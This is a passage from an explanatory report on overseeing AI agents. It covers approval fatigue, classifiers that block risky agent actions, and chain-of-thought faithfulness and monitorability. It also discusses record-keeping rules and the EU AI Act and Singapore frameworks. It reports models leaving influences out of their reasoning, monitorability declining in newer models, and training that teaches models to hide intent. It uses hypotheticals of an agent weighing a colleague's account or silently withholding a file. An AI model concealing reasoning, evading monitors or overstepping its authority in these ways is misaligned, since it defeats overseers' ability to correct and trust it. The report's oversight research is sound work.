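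Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people might adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs might solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that explanations can also make people trust an agent too much, as in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The third is that better-behaved agents might make oversight unnecessary. They reply that if training relies on people's approval, careless approvals will produce badly trained agents.

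Another reply accepts most of the diagnosis but holds that oversight is changing form, not disappearing. The *Rubber Stamp* post argues that a person who no longer approves each command can decide which files the agent must never touch and which operations need a second check, and leave routine decisions to a classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view. It finds that approval of every action is already under strain and describes a move towards several kinds of control, which operators choose according to the length and stakes of the task.

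*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, in an experiment with 48 people. The agent took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that supervising at this higher level also misses errors in details that a general plan doesn't show.

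The two positions are closer than they sound, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do alone. They differ mainly over whether people who no longer do the work will keep the skill to set good rules. Mitchell and colleagues would have people regularly do the task without AI. That uses up some of the time the agent saves and probably makes sense only where mistakes have serious consequences.

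Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others caused. A sales manager who approved the mailing would be easy to blame for the 60 forgotten customers, even if nothing on the screen mentioned them. Data & Society wants the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

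Layered summaries, which give the reader a short overview and let them open the details when something looks wrong, are the most thoroughly tested remedy. The results so far are mixed. Trace2Flow's diagram helped people judge the work, while the linked specification mainly made them faster and more confident. *HANSEL* (2026), which displays interactive evidence for a web agent's answer, reduced the effort of checking more than it helped people find errors. In trials where people reached the right verdict, they did so without leaving the display in 23 of 46 with HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 with an ordinary display.

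The overview also determines what people see. If the top layer of the renewal report shows "notices sent" and the bounced notices are two clicks down, most readers will never reach them. An overview should therefore begin with whatever is unfinished or uncertain. It should also link each claim to something other than the model's own description, because comparing sources worked best for the participants in the study by Wu and colleagues.

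Flags on consequential or irreversible steps are meant to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. The Singapore Consensus describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it is on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes setting a level of control for each kind of action in advance. A log entry may be enough for opening a web page, while a payment or a deletion needs a preview or explicit approval.

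The case for flags is strong, but the evidence is mostly indirect. People in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily identified faulty code when a failed check showed where it was. In the experiment with 48 people, intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment was recognisable as one that needed judgement. Neither study compared flagged with unflagged steps over weeks of ordinary work, when people might begin to ignore the flags as well. A flag also has to appear before the action, since a warning about emails the agent has already sent comes too late to stop them.

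Follow-up questions to the agent are popular but largely untested on their own. PISTA offers them together with explanations, corrections and alternative versions, so its results don't isolate the effect of the questions. Participants in the studies of Magentic-UI asked for a way to question the agent. But the answer comes from the same model that did the work and may be as mistaken as the report. A question helps most if the answer leads to something the reader can check, so "Which log entry shows that the notices arrived?" is better than "Did everything go well?"

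Mitchell and colleagues propose having the system question the user. It might ask what assumption a risky approval depends on before the user grants it, or ask people to write down their own view before they see the agent's. A manager who had first noted "about 800 customers in January" would look harder at a plan to email 1,150. Research on earlier decision aids suggests that such prompts reduce blind acceptance, but that people dislike systems that use them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment with the dangerous command. An employer could use planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, but could just as easily use them to monitor staff.

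A second model that reads the record gets the best results at catching dangerous actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When engineers left in the explanations and the results of the tool calls, the classifier did worse. A human reviewer might also do better by looking at the action before reading the agent's reasons.

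The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

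A classifier of this kind looks for forbidden actions, which is easier than noticing what a report leaves out. On AgentMonBench, the models missed many undisclosed decisions and raised many false alarms. Anthropic's experiment compared people with the classifier but didn't test the two together. A second reader could direct the manager to the 12 bounces, but it could also lead the manager to assume that someone else has already checked the report.

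## The line between visible work and private reasoning

People who argue about whether to show an agent's "reasoning" often misunderstand each other because the word covers several different texts. Anthropic's classifier evaluates an agent from its tool calls, without access to its explanations. Other monitors also use the chain of thought, which the sales manager usually can't open.

### Record, explanation and chain of thought

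The renewal agent's handling of the 60 customers without an end date could show up in three places:

| Text | What it might contain | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the work | 10:02 am: search for contracts ending 1–31 January 2027, 1,150 records | Anyone who checks the result |
| Explanation | "I left out 60 customers because I can't tell whether their contracts end in January." | The manager |
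| Raw chain of thought | "60 blank. Old accounts? Could email them anyway. Risky. Try shared drive, else skip." | None |

A log entry describes an event, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the model's reasons, whereas an explanation is a claim about those reasons. In its chain of thought, the model may raise an idea such as "could email them anyway" and drop it one line later, so it would be a mistake to quote that idea as the agent's intention.

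Some products show a model-written summary of the chain of thought. The summary is closer to an explanation than to the original, because the model that wrote it selected what to leave out. Readers can easily mistake it for the chain of thought itself.

### Who can read the raw text

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec describes a hidden chain of thought that guides the model's answer but isn't shown to the user or the company building a product on the model, except perhaps as a summary. OpenAI hides it because it may include unaligned content, such as reasoning about answers that would break OpenAI's rules, and for competitive reasons. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain the competitive concern in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, noting that other developers could train their own models on the text. Both are good reasons to keep the text from the public, but much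 weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has agreed to keep it secret.

Companies differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show operators. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares their documentation, OpenAI provides only summaries and a count of the tokens (words or parts of words) the model used while reasoning. Anthropic can return the full text, a summary or nothing, and returns nothing by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Google lets operators view the model's thinking in a console beside its response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own computers can read all of its reasoning.

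In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. The document lets Claude explore ideas freely while reasoning, but the reasoning should reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour, and the final answer should follow from it. Claude may decline to share its reasoning, but it shouldn't lie about it or pursue hidden agendas. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell the people it works for about anything relevant to safety, without waiting to be asked. If Claude doesn't fully help with a task, it has to make that clear, but it doesn't always have to say why.

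Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match these ideals. The constitution therefore describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and experiments are needed to test whether the reasoning text is accurate.

### Whether models write down what influenced them

Because researchers can't look up what led a model to an answer, they plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In April 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which it slipped hints into questions, some correct and some deliberately wrong, and checked whether a model that used a hint acknowledged it in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum post presenting the study. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds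 that the rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts and were also lower on harder questions.

Google DeepMind's researchers came to a much more cheerful result by asking something else. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. They measure two things that a reader can judge from the text:

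- Legibility: can the person who asked the question follow the reasoning, in the language they asked it in?
- Coverage: does the text contain all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer?

Another model grades legibility and coverage, each on a scale from 0 to 4. One worked example asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A chain of thought that contains only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it omits the step that produces the 25. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

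Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to hard questions in science, mathematics and puzzles. The table shows the average scores as a share of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These averages make coverage look better than it is. Qwen's coverage score averages about 0.19 points below the maximum. If each lapse lowered the score by one point, nearly one chain of thought in five would lack a necessary step. If each lowered it by all four points, about one in 20 would contain no usable reasoning. In some of these lapses, Qwen guessed at a crucial step and hid the guess.

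A full score for coverage also doesn't mean that the model followed the reasoning it wrote. In another version of the triangle example, the model writes out a correct derivation of the answer, 5, then rejects it and uses an invented "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92. Its final answer is still 5. The response gets full marks for coverage because a reader can see all the necessary steps.

The results of the hint tests and the coverage scores are consistent once we account for the difficulty of the step. A model can adopt a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it could hardly solve a competition problem that way, at least in 2025. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise?*, Dhoot reports this pattern across eleven models, which readily followed simple hints but had to write out any calculation a hint required.

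An agent's chain of thought may therefore not reveal its assumptions. Leaving out 60 customers takes no calculation, which makes it much more like accepting a hint than solving a competition problem, so the omission could easily be missing from the raw text.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
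|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a hint and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove part of the text and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops |

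Even good results on all of these tests wouldn't show that a monitor can catch misbehaviour. As its title indicates, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate questions. A monitor might catch an agent that writes about using a colleague's account, even if the agent misstates its motive, but miss the same plan in an accurate text full of private abbreviations. With agents, evaluators also have to check whether the reasoning matches the action and whether anyone notices the action.

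### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

The reassuring part of this evidence depends on models having to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which is becoming less necessary. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make chains of thought less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, which means deliberately shaping the reasoning text, for instance to keep a topic out of it.

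The ability to work without written reasoning rose as the model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability the model gave to each token that came next)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers try to reduce perplexity because lower perplexity generally makes models more capable, so this loss of visibility is a by-product of ordinary progress. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

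OpenAI had already reported a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* relays OpenAI's explanation that the decrease came from greater capability, not from the architecture or any direct pressure on the reasoning text. The commentary objects that OpenAI overlooked the training data, which may by now include many accounts of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. The November study makes it more plausible that such data can reduce monitorability, but it doesn't settle whether it did so in Astra.

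The decline isn't uniform. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but, after accounting for length, no better at controlling its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that can hide its reasoning also won't necessarily do so. Still, the overall trend seems clear. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

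### The case for showing users everything

The sales manager is responsible for the mailing and knows the customers better than anyone at the AI company. If the manager could read "60 blank ... else skip", they would see the gap even if the agent never wrote an assumption entry. One commenter on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* suggests that people may like reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning because it shows them when the model has misunderstood an instruction. Full access also keeps any company from deciding for the user what is relevant.

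The obvious difficulty is the amount of text, since people already overlook mistakes in much shorter records. Defenders of full access can reply that nobody has to read it all. If the reasoning were visible, the manager could search it for "60" or have another model read it.

OpenAI's two reasons are harder to answer. A company could remove dangerous passages before showing the rest, but then it would again be choosing what the user sees. The competitive problem has no neat solution, because detailed reasoning that helps a user understand the model also helps a rival train its own.

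Showing reasoning to users may also change it. If users prefer reasoning that sounds confident and polite, and their ratings feed into training, the model will learn to write it that way. The same commenter thinks companies would rather have reasoning that sounds bad but is true. That seems right for a bank checking its agent's work, but it is less clear for someone planning a holiday.

### The case for showing raw reasoning only to overseers

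Davies and Bearman want developers to give raw chains of thought to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. These readers can check for misbehaviour across thousands of runs, which no single user could do, and the developer can require them to keep what they read confidential.

The best argument for chain-of-thought monitoring comes from a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Outside access also has a precedent, since developers shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR for a pilot assessment.

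Users then have to rely on people they didn't choose, who read text the users can't see. Shareholders rely on a company's auditors in a similar way, but the auditors publish an opinion. Davies and Bearman therefore propose that developers regularly publish five things: what access outsiders have, how readable the chains of thought are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each disclosed some of this but not all of it, and their methods differ too much for a reader to compare the companies.

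Secrets can also leak. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share relevant details of a model's architecture with evaluators, but that the risk of accidental leaks is high. Restricting access to a few people reduces that risk, but it also means fewer people can notice a problem.

A more serious doubt is whether overseers can act on what they find. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway, so Davies and Bearman concede that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the legal case that capability must not advance at the expense of scrutiny. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

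### The case for reasoning without an audience

People think differently when someone is grading their notes, and a model might too. On this view, users should get the work and the evidence for it, while the model's reasoning stays a scratchpad that nobody rewards or punishes.

Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever its chain of thought mentions sending mail from someone else's account. The model can regain the reward by leaving the account alone or by using it without mentioning it. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties put pressure on models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. The chain of thought would then look better but be less useful to a monitor. Emmons and colleagues similarly advise against training on their own legibility and coverage scores, because a measure stops being useful once a model learns to score well on it.

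Developers can keep private reasoning free of rewards and still check it for dangerous plans. A monitor may read every line, and may even stop the agent, as long as its verdicts don't feed into training. That separation is hard to keep up in practice. A developer who sees troubling reasoning in one version of a model but not in another will be tempted to release the second, and over several generations that choice could have some of the same effect as a reward.

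Some researchers reply that training on the text isn't always harmful. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* tested pairs of rewards, one for the reasoning and one for the output, on two tasks, which were planting a hidden flaw in code and keeping track of coin flips. When reasoning that scored well also helped the model reach the right output, the training reinforced useful text. The researchers could largely predict from the pair of rewards whether a monitor would still work after training.

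Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and reward reasoning for being informative. In their method, the information in a chain of thought is

uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought.

The method doesn't need a monitor, so the model never learns what a monitor looks for. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose chains of thought had been damaged by earlier training, and it helped with undamaged models too. But text can be informative about the output without giving the real reason for it. For example, someone who reads "I'll leave out the 60 customers" knows exactly what the agent will do but not why.

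Small mistakes in training may also do less harm than people fear. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. The outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. These results narrow the worry but don't remove it. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks is still a bad idea, but it might be safe to reward it for what it tells a reader.

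### The case for trusting only actions

An overseer who judges an agent only by its tool calls and their results can't be misled by a persuasive explanation. If the agent sent an email, nothing it wrote beforehand changes that. In the hint tests, the models usually didn't mention a known influence on their answers, and Anthropic's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's explanations. Judging only tool calls and results will also still work if models stop writing down their reasoning.

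Monitoring only an agent's actions and outputs can miss harmful plans, because many consist of harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, also found that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

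Someone who trusts only actions could fairly object that this advantage is specific to the models of 2025. Measurement can settle the question, and Davies and Bearman propose that developers test a monitor with the actions alone, with the reasoning alone and with both. If reading the reasoning stops helping, overseers should spend their time elsewhere. For now, it would be rash to discard a useful signal because it is sometimes wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, because every method misses some misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) takes the same position for the industry.

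The manager also can't learn everything they need from the agent's actions. An agent that deliberately left out the 60 customers could have run the same search, with the same result, as one that never noticed them. Replaying the run wouldn't show which happened. The manager can find out only if the agent has to state its choices.

### A criterion for what belongs in the record

These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. The evidence favours giving users the work and the evidence behind it, giving overseers the raw reasoning text under an agreement, and not rewarding reasoning during training for sounding pleasant. It is still unclear which of its considerations the agent should write up for the manager.

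"Everything the model thought about" would reproduce the chain of thought, and "everything the agent did" would leave out the reason for the missing 60. A better rule looks at choices:

A consideration belongs in the record if a different choice at that point would have changed the result, the cost or a side effect that someone must answer for.

Nobody needs to see the raw reasoning to apply this rule. A reader can ask what would have happened otherwise, and an engineer can sometimes find out by rerunning the step in a test system. The table shows how the rule applies to the renewal task.

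| Choice | If the agent had chosen differently | In the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 60 customers | Up to 60 more people would have received a notice | Yes |
| Use the full export to see who has opted out of email | The agent would have handled less private data but written to people who had opted out | Yes |
| Don't pay $2 per contract to look up the 60 end dates | The company would have spent $120 | Yes |
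| Fill in the notices before checking for duplicates, not after | The same notices would have gone out | No |
| Send the notices in alphabetical order | The same people would have received them | No |

A choice that seemed not to affect the result can begin to affect it during the work. If the agent sends notices in alphabetical order and the mail provider blocks the sales address after 500, customers late in the alphabet receive nothing, so the order has affected the result. The agent should therefore apply the rule again when something goes wrong.

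"Changed the result" also needs a sensible reading. Writing "Hello" instead of "Dear" would have changed every notice, but the manager wouldn't have cared. The test is whether the person responsible for the work might have wanted to choose differently. Applying it takes judgement, and an agent that misjudges what the manager cares about will leave the wrong things out of the record.

The rule can't help with a choice the agent never noticed, so the operator still has to make the agent account for every record.

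### A rejected harmful option

Suppose the provider does block the sales address after 500 notices, and the agent has access to a colleague's account. The agent considers sending the other 650 from that account, decides against it and stops.

The rule has to compare the agent's choice with options that the reader might reasonably have wanted or needs to prevent. Taken literally, it covers any option that would have had a side effect. That includes the rejected idea of using the account, but it also includes deleting the customer database, and no record can list every harm that an agent avoided.

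With that amendment, the record should contain the block, the decision to stop and the names of the 650 customers still waiting. It should also mention that the agent could have sent mail from the colleague's account, which the manager wouldn't have wanted, so that the operator can remove the permission before another agent uses it. A passing idea that the agent could never have carried out can stay in the chain of thought.

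Overseers have a different interest in the same passage. If agents start weighing such shortcuts more often, that is an early warning, even if they reject them every time. This is a good reason to keep the raw text where overseers can read it, but not to make the agent list the shortcuts it considered for the manager, who might punish an agent for reporting them honestly and trust one that left them out.

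But if the agent tried an option, such as logging in to the colleague's account to see whether it worked, that is an action and belongs in the trace and the final report. If the rejected option was dangerous, such as a method for getting around a security system, the record should name the kind of option and leave out the instructions.

### A suspicion about the user

Suppose the manager asks the agent to send the full customer export to a private email address. The agent suspects the manager is about to leave and take the customer list to a competitor.

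If the agent acts on its suspicion by sending a shortened file without comment, the manager will believe the file is complete. Because the suspicion changed the result, the record has to show that the agent held something back. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also disclose this, but it may keep its reasons private. If the agent sends the full file, the record still has to show where it went, because refusing would have kept the customers' data inside the company, and someone may have to answer for its release.

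The record doesn't need the accusation in either case. The agent can record that the address is outside the company, that the file contains payment histories, and whether it sent the file. Anyone can check these facts, and they leave room for an innocent explanation, such as a broken work laptop. If the agent writes that the manager may be stealing data, that line could stay for years in a log that many engineers can open, and the manager might never get a chance to answer it.

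If the agent leaves out a correct suspicion, the facts may look routine, and nobody will investigate. The agent could alert someone else in the company, but it would then be reporting a person based on a guess, and the evidence on how well models judge their own certainty is not encouraging.

The operator can avoid most of this by requiring in advance a second person's approval for any export to an outside address. The agent then asks for that approval no matter who makes the request or what it suspects. Its suspicion no longer affects what happens to the file, so the suspicion can stay in the chain of thought.

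## Laws, standards and current practice

An operator can choose to require a second person's approval before an agent exports customer data. Depending on where it operates and what it uses the agent for, others may be able to oblige it to require that approval or to keep a record of the export.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists these by area of use, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Sending renewal notices falls under neither annex, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't require the company to keep a log. If the company used an agent to shortlist job applicants, that use would fall under Annex III and bring many more duties.

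*Article 12* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for other systems, so the maker of a recruitment agent, for example, must decide for itself which events are relevant.

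Under *Article 13*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must give the deployer (the organisation that uses it) instructions that describe the system's limits and known risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. *Article 14* requires human oversight by people who can interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely, and who stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

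Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to competent people and tell job applicants that it is using the system. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a similar duty for providers to keep the logs they control. These duties do not apply to someone who books a holiday through an agent, because the definitions reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* exclude personal, non-professional use.

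*Article 86* gives people the right to ask the deployer to explain a decision based on an Annex III system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that an agent ranked the applications and counted short periods of employment against the applicant. If the agent assumed that missing dates in a CV meant unemployment, the deployer can explain that only if the record contains the assumption. The log may be gone if the applicant asks after eight months.

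An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that this right is unlikely to change much, because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that technical standards were late and companies lacked official guidance.

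The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26. But it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit some duties for AI in products. These duties could include logging.

The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter and has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But its right to an explanation depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which apply only from December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant can use it before then.

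### Singapore's framework and other voluntary texts

Singapore addresses agents directly. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for them in January 2026, which Conventus Law describes as an addition to the country's non-binding ones. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May, with an update in June. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

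- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment or sending a message;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- anything for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount.

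The renewal notices would need approval because nobody can take back an email.

In the framework, IMDA also suggests logging the agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can check them, and prompting the agent to summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it starts. For complex work, it thinks people should be able to edit the plan, not just accept or reject it. Operators should make sure that nobody can delete the records of failed runs.

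In one of the framework's case studies, Google and Singaporean agencies tested whether an agent that helps people apply for social assistance would leave out personal details the application didn't need. It included them in a significant number of cases. The logged reasoning showed that the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had been given. These mistakes call for different instructions, and the finished form wouldn't have shown which mistake the agent had made.

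In another case study, the data company Terminal 3 describes how it limits an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. The credential is close to the written scope of autonomy that OpenAI proposed, and the hardware enforces it even if the model doesn't comply.

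IMDA suggests adding a confidence score to approval requests, but agents' confidence scores are often a poor guide to whether their work is right. It also suggests treating a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, though the rate alone can't show that.

In May 2026, cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued voluntary guidance on AI agents. China published opinions on agents the same month. Such opinions are policy documents, not statutes, but they steer officials and companies and may lead to binding rules.

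Chinese industry has also made a voluntary commitment to flag critical operations as they happen. In the renewal task, a flag at 2:40 pm, when the agent sends the first 50 notices, would come too late for those 50 customers but would still give the manager 35 minutes to stop the other 1,100 notices.

### What the texts leave out

The table compares the two most detailed texts.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 12–14, 26 and 86 | Singapore's framework |
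|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Voluntary |
| Plan | No requirement | Log it and let people edit it |
| Assumptions | No requirement, though an explanation may reveal them | Have the agent summarise its understanding and ask questions |
| Trace | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Log each step and prevent deletion |
| Whether the record is true | No test | A warning that written reasoning may be unfaithful |

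The last row is the weakest in both. The AI Act requires a system's instructions to be "complete, correct and clear", but the explanation of a decision only has to be "clear and meaningful". A court would presumably expect the explanation to be true as well. The deployer would then have to know whether it is, which is difficult if it came from the model.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. Article 12 is short, and regulators may not accept such a broad reading of it. Even so, the common log format does have a gap, because it doesn't show who authorised an action.

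### What developers disclose

Without a binding duty, companies decide for themselves what to show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed tool calls, so users had little to check the summary against. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

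Less public information was available about safety. The index has eight safety entries for each agent, on matters such as internal and outside testing, and 135 of the 240 entries were empty. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications.

Outsiders learn even less about these agents. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six agents identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify that a request came from that agent. Such a signature would also make the website's log much more useful to an auditor.

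The researchers worked from public documents and correspondence and didn't test the agents. An empty entry means only that they found no information, so the company may still have a relevant practice. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for a wider set of safeguards in 63 public documents about agents. The table shows how many documents described each safeguard.

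| Safeguard | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checks of the result | 4 | 36 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 |
| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

Many documents mentioned human review without explaining when it happened or what the reviewer saw. A check counted as clearly independent only if the document showed that the checker was separate from the agent or used different evidence, so asking the same model again didn't automatically qualify.

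These counts don't measure how common the safeguards are. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did the main coding, and 46 of the documents were research papers, which seldom have a reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the other 17, which included technical documentation and governance frameworks, showed the same pattern. Eleven clearly described tools, nine described traces, and only one described a checkpoint.

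Shi and DiFranzo worry that a detailed log can become a substitute for accountability. The user receives a full account of what the agent did but has to find the agent's mistakes, when it may be too late to prevent them. A customer who received the wrong notice is even worse off, because they have no log and may not know that an agent was involved.

### Whether the law should require more

The best argument for a legal duty is that a company that dislikes an agent's records can buy another product, but its customers and job applicants have no say in the choice. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a decision if they don't know why it went against them, and that deployers then operate without adequate scrutiny. The gaps in the index suggest that companies won't fill them unprompted,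 and Staufer and colleagues conclude that structured requirements may be needed.

The costs vary a great deal, and storage is probably the smallest. In a typical Claude Code session, the model writes nearly 10,000 words, or about 60 kilobytes. If the harness saved all the text so far at each of 40 steps, the log would be roughly 1.2 megabytes. At that size, 1,000 sessions a day would produce about 220 gigabytes of logs in six months, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Screenshots and long tool results would increase the total considerably.

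Delay is a bigger problem, though it comes mainly from approvals. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. That is sensible for a payment, but an agent that needs approval on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

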